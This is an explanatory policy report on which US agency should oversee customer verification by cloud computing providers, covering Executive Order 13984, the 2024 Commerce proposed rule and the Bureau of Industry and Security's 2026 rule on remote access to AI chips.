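# Which US agency should oversee customer verification by cloud computing providers

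## What a lead agency for cloud customer verification would do

Cloud providers rent out computing power over a network, and several US laws, rules and proposals would make them check who their customers are. Bankers call this kind of check "know your customer", or KYC. For a cloud provider, customer verification means establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the computing for. A federal agency would have to write the detailed requirements, review what providers submit and penalize those that don't comply. The lead agency is the one responsible for this work, even if others help. There are six candidates for the role.

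Interest in the question comes mostly from AI. Developers train and run the most advanced models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips. Building one costs a great deal before it earns anything, which is why, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developers so often rent. (Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for the same technology, because President Trump ordered them in September 2026 to drop "AI" from non-statutory documents, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)

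### What a provider knows about its customers

A customer can rent a chip by opening an account, entering a means of payment and choosing a chip model, region and price. The provider charges by the hour and, according to *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to run published AI models, sells spare capacity at a discount. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are well-known sellers. Resellers and online marketplaces, which *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) discusses from the renter's side, also offer chips, so the company that owns a chip may deal only with a middleman.

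Heim and colleagues talked to providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what records they keep.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, billing address, card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Chips requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a likely cost in speed |
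| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a likely cost in speed |
| Content | Code and data | No | Does not arise |

A cloud provider knows more about how much computing a customer uses than about who the customer is. It may know almost nothing about the customer's true owner or what the computing is for, both of which verification is supposed to establish.

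Ownership looks like the easier of the two. In an early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) would have providers collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity and nationality of every beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company; the Treasury definition they adopt covers anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25 percent. They expect customers to have this information ready because banks already require it, which seems right for honest customers. For a well-funded customer that is trying to hide, Heim and colleagues think a provider may need to go as far as commissioning intelligence reports.

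A customer's purpose is harder to verify. A provider can ask what the chips are for, but it has few ways to test the answer. The large clouds have also started to sell what *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) describes as confidential virtual machines, which even the provider cannot see into. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates methods of checking on exported chips, and it gives comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business a "low" rating for effectiveness.

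Providers can infer some of what customers are doing from how they use the hardware. A customer who orders thousands of chips on a very fast network and keeps them steadily busy for weeks is probably training a large model. Software trained to classify AI jobs from power and processor readings has reached 95 percent accuracy, though Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves under controlled conditions. They add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when each mistake sends a regulator a report about an innocent customer.

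### Three purposes

People who favor verification want it for different reasons, and the reasons pull apart once one asks which customers to check.

One purpose of customer verification is to keep advanced computing from rival states. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in 2023, as Egan and Heim pointed out, a Chinese company could still use the same chips over a network without owning any. To do this, the lead agency needs to know where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing the whole group rents. Small rentals hardly matter. Egan and Heim oppose a flat ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can shut off access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported one.

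Another purpose of customer verification is to catch criminals and hackers, who may well be American. The size of a rental is a poor guide to the risk, since a person can do serious damage with a few machines rented for an afternoon on a stolen card. Investigators want the customer's real name, a payment trail and records that are kept after the account closes.

The last task is to identify who is developing dangerous AI, such as models that could run cyberattacks on their own or help a novice make a biological weapon. Most of the companies that could build such a model are well known, and the government can ask them what they are training. In June 2026 President Trump sought a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Verification by cloud providers would also identify developers who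 do not come forward. Egan and Heim would use the total amount of computing as the trigger, starting at the level used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. They concede that some worrying models need far less computing.

**The choice of lead agency depends on which of these purposes comes first.** An agency that specializes in tracking foreign ownership would suit the contest with rival states but would be poorly placed to judge a training run in California. The staff who could judge the training run may have no experience opening criminal cases.

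Egan and Heim hoped that one scheme, run by the Commerce Department, could serve both export control and public safety. It might, because both concern large customers. The same scheme would be poorly suited to fighting crime. A threshold high enough to single out the leading AI developers would miss nearly every hacker, while one low enough to catch hackers would make providers ask for identity documents from students and small businesses. That would greatly strengthen the privacy objections that critics of customer verification have raised from the start. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a 2024 judgment by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that verification at cloud providers conflicts with existing privacy rules.

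### Three customers

Three invented customers make the differences concrete.

Customer A is the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. It rents 400 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips in a Malaysian data center. Its account lists a Malaysian company with a Malaysian address, which may be accurate. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales 2026) describes a close parallel in Norway, where the British provider Nscale rented the chips to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Spring brought in 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue, but Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer. Nscale may well have known that ByteDance owned Spring, but an official relying only on the filings would not have.

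In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that an exporter needs a license to ship advanced chips to a company like A, wherever it is. But A is renting, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes renting as central to the bureau's November 2026 rule.

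Customer B is a Delaware company that rents 3,000 chips in Virginia. Its owners are foreign and have hidden this. Delaware does not ask for beneficial owners when it registers a company, so the provider sees an American firm with American papers, using chips that never leave the country. Whether B matters to export control officials, the police or neither depends on who its owners are, which the provider cannot see.

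Customer C is a US citizen whose rented chips appear to be used to build hacking tools. C has given a real name and a valid card, so the remaining question is C's purpose. Security professionals legitimately write attack software to test the defenses of clients who have hired them. The provider cannot read C's code, so it can judge C's purpose only from outward signs, such as odd network traffic or a complaint from a victim.

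For anyone looking for dangerous AI, scale is the natural place to start, and here the provider's billing records are enough for a rough calculation. The most computing a customer can have used is

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time rented.

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so customer A's 400 chips can perform at most about 9 × 10¹⁷. In a 2023 executive order, since revoked, President Biden told developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A would need about three and a half years of continuous running at full speed to reach that threshold. If customer B's 3,000 chips are of the same generation, B would need just under six months. Real training runs reach well under half of peak speed, so both would take at least twice as long. By this measure, B deserves a few questions,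 A can wait and C would go unnoticed, though someone worried about China would put A first.

### Four tasks and five tests

The lead agency would have four tasks. It would write the rules on which customers are covered, what documents providers must collect, and how long they must keep them. It would receive reports from providers. It would assess those reports to identify the few that matter, inspecting a provider's records where necessary. It would also penalize providers that break the rules.

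Different agencies can hold different tasks. When BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this before. An agency that issues rules written elsewhere will still have to explain them to providers and defend them in court.

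Receiving reports may be the task that most needs a single agency, because each provider sees only its own accounts. A customer rejected by one provider can go to another, or split a large project among several so that no provider notices it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the main limit on what providers' records can reveal. Providers could share information with each other, though Egan and Heim caution that antitrust law may restrict this among competitors. An agency that receives reports from all providers can combine them to detect these customers.

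Five tests serve to compare the candidates.

Legal authority depends on which statute lets the agency make demands of a cloud provider, and what the penalty is for not complying. Authority over exports does not automatically cover a customer such as C, an American renting from an American company.

Staff need enough technical expertise to interpret the records. They need to know what 3,000 chips on a fast network can do and how far to trust software that labels a job as training. They also have to revise any computing threshold as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

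Access to intelligence matters most for customer B. Corporate registries and the provider's files may show nothing wrong, and the only evidence of who really owns the customer may be in a classified report. The agency has to be able to see that report and act on it without revealing its source.

An agency's enforcement culture is what its staff usually do when a company fails to comply. Some agencies open an investigation, while others offer advice and rely on goodwill. The history of bank reporting rules suggests that this difference has a large effect on compliance. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce those rules from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also became more evasive, so the gain was smaller than the number of reports implies.

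The last test is which customers the agency can reach: foreigners only or Americans too, and chips abroad as well as chips at home.

### The candidates

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and punishes violations. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as short of money and working with outdated technology as of July 2026, even with a $450 million budget request pending for the next fiscal year.
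- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also in the Commerce Department, as a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests AI models and drafts guidance that companies are free to ignore.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian federal agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend their networks. It deals with companies largely on a voluntary footing.
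- The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the Bank Secrecy Act, under which banks and some other businesses identify customers and report suspicious activity. It already performs all four tasks, for banks.
- A new federal AI regulator exists only in proposals, so it has no department and no present job. Congress would have to create it, and could write its powers to fit.
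- An interagency committee would seat several departments at one table, on the pattern of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs. That committee's main job is to review foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security.

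## The 2021 executive order and the 2024 proposed rule on foreign cloud customers

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Commerce published a proposed rule in 2024 but seems never to have finalized it. The order still stands, so Commerce already has the authority to impose this requirement.

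### The two orders

The 2021 order dealt with foreign hackers, who can rent a server in the United States, attack from it and abandon it before American investigators have the legal papers to ask who rented it. Renting through a foreign reseller that keeps no records is even safer for them. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, called this a longstanding loophole that the order would close.

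The White House's order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations. These would require providers to record each foreign customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in. Commerce could exempt providers with good security practices, and it could restrict accounts linked to particular countries or people. The order set no deadline for a final rule. Commerce missed the deadline for a proposal, and in September 2021 it instead published a list of questions, which drew 21 comments.

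President Biden extended the cloud policy to AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order directed Commerce to require American cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person rents their computing to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers identify customers and pass on reports of training runs.

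### The proposed rule

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's January proposal, would have implemented both orders. It defines a provider as any US person that rents out computing on which customers can run software they choose. The definition includes American resellers but excludes foreign subsidiaries of American companies, after commenters in 2021 objected that the order didn't reach them. A customer is foreign unless it is a US citizen, a permanent resident, a company organized under US law or someone located in the United States.

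Each provider would write its own customer identification program, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) likened to what banks have had for many years. A program could vary with the size and risks of the business, but it had to include these steps:

1. Ask each new customer for enough information to decide whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account.
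2. From a foreign customer, or an American company with a foreign beneficial owner, collect roughly the details listed in the 2021 order. (The bureau dropped national identification numbers as too burdensome.)
3. Check these against documents, or by other means, until the provider has a reasonable belief about who the customer is.
4. Refuse, restrict or close the account if the check fails.
5. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

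The proposal uses the same 25 percent or "substantial control" test for beneficial owners as Egan and Heim, and counts only individuals. The provider would therefore learn people's names but not necessarily the chain of companies above the customer. If shareholdings are widely spread, perhaps nobody reaches 25 percent, and the provider would identify only whoever exercises "substantial control", a phrase the bureau asked the public to help define.

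Providers would keep the customer records, so an investigator who wanted a customer's name would still have to ask the provider. Each year, Commerce would receive a certification describing how the provider verifies customers and detects abuse, how many customers it has, who its foreign resellers are, and how many foreign accounts it could not verify. Commerce could also require a provider to submit its written verification program within ten days, assess providers it considered risky, and request an audit. Because Commerce would not routinely receive customer names, it would have no way to notice a customer splitting one project among several providers.

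A provider could qualify for an exemption from the identification program by running an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. This is a written plan, approved by senior management, for spotting and acting on warning signs such as suspicious identity papers, odd account activity or complaints from victims. Joining an industry consortium that shares analysis would count in the provider's favor, as would voluntary help to police. Commerce would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before granting an exemption.

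Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs. A provider would have 15 days to report once it knew that a foreign person was using, or could use, its service to train a covered model. A provider that deliberately avoided the facts would count as knowing them. The report would include the customer's name and ultimate beneficial owner, the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protects the finished model from theft. The requirement would also cover deals other than ordinary rentals, such as the bureau's example of an American company that invests in a foreign developer partly with computing credits and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model.

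The proposed rule left out the technical conditions needed to determine which models it would cover. The bureau said it would set these in later notices and that they might include an amount of computing. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out in April 2024 that the conditions had not appeared (CDT 2024). It also thought the general definition would cover almost any large model, because the listed dangers include generating disinformation as well as writing attack code.

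The proposal's strongest tools are its "special measures", which would let Commerce prohibit or put conditions on certain accounts. These could be accounts held by a particular foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking, or by people in a country from which significant numbers of foreign persons do so. Commerce would first have to consult six other departments and offices and weigh the cost to American providers. A measure would last up to a year, and Commerce could extend it.

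### Emergency powers as the legal basis

Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and require people to keep records of them. In April 2015, President Obama declared the emergency over cyberattacks. It lapses unless the president renews it each year.

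This approach appeals to an agency because it doesn't require a new law from Congress and the penalties are heavy. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If customer B rents its 3,000 chips at $3 an hour each, six months of use costs about $39 million, so a provider that broke the rules in its dealings with B could owe nearly $80 million. A willful violation can mean a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

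The main limit on Commerce's authority under IEEPA is that a transaction must involve a foreign interest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, doubted that IEEPA lets Commerce regulate dealings entirely among Americans. This is a real difficulty, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Commerce could reasonably have answered that asking is a small, necessary step toward regulating foreigners, and that the rule stops applying to an account once everyone behind it is found to be American. That answer would be much weaker if Commerce wanted to keep records on Americans as an end in itself.

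IEEPA also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and informational materials such as publications and films. In late 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption for informational materials to block Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok. Renting out a processor looks like an ordinary commercial service, so an identity check would probably survive a challenge based on these exemptions. A special measure that shut down a foreign newspaper's website would be harder to defend.

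These powers are tied to the particular emergency declared. The one behind Executive Order 13984 concerns malicious cyber activity, which probably explains why the AI provisions cover models that could be used for hacking. Commerce could not use the order to keep computing from a Chinese company simply because it competes with American ones. The president would have to declare a different emergency or broaden this one, or the government would have to use another law, as the bureau did for its November 2026 rule on remote access, which works through export licenses.

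### Customers A, B and C under the proposal

Whether the proposal covers customer A, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, depends on whom A rents from. It would not apply if A rents from a Malaysian provider with its own chips or from the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, because neither is a US person under the proposal. If A rents directly from an American company, or from a Malaysian reseller of American capacity, someone would have to identify A's beneficial owners, which would probably reveal a Chinese founder.

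A could then keep renting. The proposed rule would require providers to identify foreign customers, but only a special measure would stop A from renting, and Commerce would need evidence of hacking by A or from its country to impose one. The provider might also never have to report A's training. If Commerce had set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, A's 400 chips would have needed more than three years to reach it.

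The proposed rule could cover customer B even though B is a Delaware company and therefore a US person. Providers would have to ask American companies about their beneficial owners too, and a single foreign owner would bring the account under the rule. But B's owners are hiding, so B would name an American front man. The provider would check his passport and find it genuine. The provider has no access to intelligence that might expose him. Commerce could consult the agencies that have it, but it couldn't ask about him because it wouldn't receive his name.

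Customer C, the American who seems to be using rented chips to make hacking tools, shows an identity document and faces no further checks because C is not a foreign customer. IEEPA gives Commerce no obvious way to do more. Oddly, C is more likely to attract attention at an exempt provider, because deterrence programs cover abuse by customers of any nationality.

### The objections

Friedman, in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, counts nearly 500 comments on the 2024 proposal. Even among the critics, CDT supported the proposal's aims and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them important. The disagreement was about whether the rule would achieve those aims and what burdens it would impose.

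Commerce estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide because Commerce didn't know whether the rule would cover 25 companies or 1,837. It assumed that one identity check takes 20 minutes and costs $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review, or roughly 13 to 115 times as much. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a bank reviewing a client looks into much more than identity. But 20 minutes seems short for tracing the owners of a company with several layers of ownership, and these are the most important companies to check.

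The coalition also objected to the breadth of the rule. The bureau intended it to cover content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, and proxy services, which relay a customer's traffic. The coalition thought it might also cover blogging platforms and online storage, so that ordinary people would have to prove their identity to keep a blog. The bureau had defended its broad definition by pointing out that hackers can use all these services, but a rule aimed at large AI training runs would not need to cover them.

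On privacy, CDT pointed out that very few documents prove someone is a US person. A driver's license doesn't, because foreign visitors can get one. Providers would end up asking Americans for passports, birth certificates or green cards and keeping copies in case Commerce audited them. CDT wanted providers to destroy these copies promptly. It also thought two years was too long to keep foreigners' records, and warned that the files would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. The Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2024), which works on privacy and free expression, raised similar concerns about collecting and disclosing so much data.

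CDT's legal objection was narrower, and probably the hardest to answer. The Stored Communications Act generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before a cloud provider hands over a customer's name, address and payment details. The training reports would contain those details, and providers would send them to the government without any of these. CDT argued that IEEPA's general terms can't override such a specific law. It had no legal objection to providers keeping records.

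Several commenters expected foreign customers to leave for providers in other countries. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) added that collecting the data could put American companies in breach of local privacy laws and existing contracts. Commerce had received a similar objection in 2021 and replied in the proposal that those laws either did not protect the information or had exceptions that covered it. Commerce gave no figure for lost business.

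The evidence that identity checks would reduce hacking is thin. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, made up of industry executives, concluded in September 2023 that checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse and might cause friction with allies. The members had an interest in that conclusion, but Commerce offered little against it and admitted that it could not count the attacks or put a value on the benefits. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) complained that almost a decade into the emergency the public still knew little about the threat or how the new rule would fit with other efforts against it. The bureau's only response on overlap was that the proposal duplicated no other federal rule.

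One argument for the proposal is that a record can help an investigator after an attack even if it didn't deter the attacker. But the record must lead to the attacker, and a careful hacker will have used a stolen identity. Partly for this reason, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2024), a think tank, preferred the exemption route, provided that Commerce specified what a deterrence program must contain and gave providers a fair process before withdrawing an exemption.

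### What became of the proposal

Agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule, but the Department of Commerce does not seem to have issued one. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This removed the instruction to collect training reports, the part of the proposal most useful for finding unknown AI developers. It also removed the explicit duty to make foreign resellers check their customers, though the 2021 order mentions people who sublet cloud services and might support some of that duty on its own.

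Executive Order 13984 remains in effect. In March 2026 the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the emergency for another year. It lists both Executive Order 13984 and Executive Order 14110 and marks only 14110 as revoked. Commerce could therefore still issue identity rules for foreign customers, although it would be wise to ask for comments again so long after the proposal. The order required Commerce only to propose a rule, which it has done.

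Commerce gave the work to its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, a part of the Bureau of Industry and Security that also reviews foreign technology in American supply chains. According to the law firm Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the office would also have enforced a final rule. Steptoe, another law firm, describes the office as newly created in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, and Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* adds that it had done relatively little enforcement.

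So the bureau's long experience of punishing export violations would not automatically have carried over. Under the proposal, a tip about a cloud provider would go to this office and would not count as a report under the export rules. Commerce also planned for few staff. It estimated that reviewing providers' notifications would cost the government $409,200, which pays for 4,000 hours at the hourly rate it used, or about two people for a year. But its own formula, 500 notifications with two people spending ten hours on each, comes to $1,023,000, enough for five people.

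## The Bureau of Industry and Security and its 2026 rule on remote access

Most of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with export licenses, the permits companies need before they send sensitive goods abroad. Since November 19, 2026, data centers outside the United States have had to find out which of their customers belong to Chinese companies, because this affects whether they need a license for American AI chips. The bureau is therefore using licenses to do part of what the 2024 identity proposal was meant to do but never did.

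The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the public has commented. Comments close on January 19, 2027. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the 132-page rule relies on the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

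### Why renting out a chip was not an export

The 2018 law gives the bureau power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses the item, or what they use it for, within a single foreign country.

When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Singapore, the chip stays in Singapore and only the results of its calculations are sent to Shanghai. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power this way is not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau took the same view of software that foreigners use on an American server without downloading it.

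These opinions became awkward after October 2022, because Chinese companies could rent AI chips abroad that the new controls stopped them from buying. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies.

The new rule regulates the chip according to whom the data center serves, which mostly avoids the question of whether BIS has power over remote access. If BIS had instead withdrawn the opinions and declared that renting out a chip is an export, it would have had to show that a law about items also covers a service. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers doubt it has that power already. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position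 without entirely reversing it. A data center still needs no license to rent a few dozen chips to a Chinese company.

### How § 744.24 works

The bureau has long restricted goods according to their intended use, for example when a buyer wants them for a missile program. The new section of the export rules, § 744.24, applies this method to data centers. A company needs a license when all of the following hold:

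1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a server containing such chips, or related software or technology. Memory chips sold separately do not count.
2. The company exports the item, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country.
3. The company has "knowledge" that the item will go into a data center that provides computing, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.
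4. The computing provided to those companies exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of computing power.

Officials then decide applications case by case. The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, so a data center in Norway needs a license if it serves enough Chinese customers. Johnson instead describes the restrictions as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

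In the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. The bureau can infer this awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. An exporter may well have knowledge if it sees that a Chinese AI company paid for a Malaysian data center's building and never asks the data center about its customers, but probably does not if it asks, checks the answer and is deceived by a good forgery.

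The exporter's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. If the data center takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, the duty shifts to whoever owns or operates the data center. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. The bureau treats a change in how the chips are used inside a foreign country as an in-country transfer, so it can regulate a rental agreement without calling the rental an export. The operator also cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* exemption for foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts.

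Operators that served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The wording is vague, perhaps because the bureau had said in its own opinions to these operators that renting was outside the export rules. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable. The threat should still give any operator that wants to buy the next generation of American chips a reason to comply.

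The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or choose what people see on social media. The bureau says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception is hard to enforce because the same chips can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next. Providers can't read the customer's code, so they would have to rely on what the customer tells them and on how heavily the chips are used. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could plausibly claim the exception for much of what it does.

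### Whose ownership matters

The rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories. They must find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This goes beyond the bureau's general "know your customer" guidance for exporters, which usually doesn't require them to verify what a customer tells them unless they see warning signs.

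The diligence covers more than the license requirement does. Suppose a Chinese investor holds 40 percent of an AI company headquartered in Singapore. The data center's diligence should uncover the stake, but the stake alone doesn't trigger the license requirement, because neither the company nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. That gives Chinese developers a reason to move their headquarters out of China. Regulators would then have to decide whether a company run from Beijing, with a registered address and a few staff in Singapore, has really moved.

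The 2024 proposal covered only the individuals who own a customer. The chain of companies that own the customer is more useful for export control because it leads to the ultimate parent's headquarters.

### What the threshold means in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. If a chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest result counts. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000. This figure and those below are based on Nvidia's published speeds.

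| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 (2022–2023) | 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 335 |
| GB200 (faster Blackwell version) | 40,000 | about 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | about 200 |

This is small by industry standards, since 335 B200s fit into 42 standard servers.

TPP measures speed, so how long a customer uses the chips does not affect whether it crosses the threshold. A customer just below 12,000,000 TPP could perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16-bit precision (12,000,000 trillion divided by 16). Running continuously at full speed for a year, it could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At the speeds real training runs reach, the customer would need two years or more to match that 2023 model. The threshold therefore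 seems low enough to keep a rival from training a leading model from scratch as one customer in one data center.

Adding up a customer's computing is harder when the customer uses several data centers. The rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Large cloud providers commonly connect their sites this way, so a provider might have to add up its Chinese customers' chips across several countries. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating these customers' computing from the rest.

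Small providers with no connection to one another do not combine their totals. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 300 B200s from each of four such providers, a total of 1,200 chips and more than 43 million TPP, without any of them exceeding the threshold. Each provider would know only about the 300 chips it rented out. Training one model across all four would be slow and awkward, but the developer could train several smaller models or run a finished one for its customers.

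It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers from the listed countries combined. The rule's background section refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If a data center has two unrelated Chinese customers with 200 B200s each, it would need a license only if the customers are counted together. The law firm suggests that companies consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

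### The three customers under the new rule

Customer A, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, rents 400 Blackwell chips. If they are B200s, they total 14.4 million TPP, a fifth more than the threshold. A's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the data center needs a license. If the data center was already serving A before November 19, it has until February 17 to get the license. If it takes A on now, it needs the license first. This applies whether the data center's owner is Malaysian or American. The 2024 proposal did not cover the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company.

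Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to any customer in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if exporters file reports, which Stan says are due monthly. An American cloud company could therefore receive new chips in Malaysia without a country license, but it would still need a license under § 744.24 to serve A.

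Customer A can easily avoid the license requirement by giving up 67 of its 400 chips. The remaining 333 come to 11,988,000 TPP, so the data center needs no license to serve A, provided that A is its only customer of this kind. A loses about a sixth of its computing power and can rent more from another provider.

Customer B, the Delaware company with hidden foreign owners, rents 3,000 chips in Virginia. If these are B200s, they total 108 million TPP, nine times the threshold. The rule's background section refers to data centers "wherever located", but its summary refers to "overseas data centers". The three events in the statute suggest that the rule does not cover a data center in the United States. Delivering a chip to Virginia from an American warehouse is not an export. Bringing one in from a factory in Taiwan is not a reexport, which must be between two foreign countries. A change of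 use in Virginia is not an in-country transfer, because the law defines that as a change within a foreign country.

So the rule almost certainly does not restrict B's provider, and would not even if B's owners were openly Chinese. The rule puts fewer limits on renting chips to Chinese companies inside the United States than anywhere else. The phrase "wherever located" may still have an effect through linked data centers. If an American cloud provider connects its Virginia site to one in Ireland, it might have to count B's chips in Virginia when it ships new chips to Ireland, though the bureau may not intend that.

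BIS has one power that does not depend on an export. It can restrict what US persons do to support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military and intelligence services, wherever they do it. In May 2025 the bureau warned that providing computing to train AI models for companies from D:5 countries could fall under these restrictions. But the restrictions apply only if the provider knows about the military or intelligence purpose, and B's provider doesn't know who B's owners are.

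The Biden administration took another approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced, treated the trained model as the export. Faegre Drinker (2025) described one warning sign in the rule for cloud providers inside the United States, which was training an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The November rule abolishes the control on weights, so the warning has lost most of its legal relevance.

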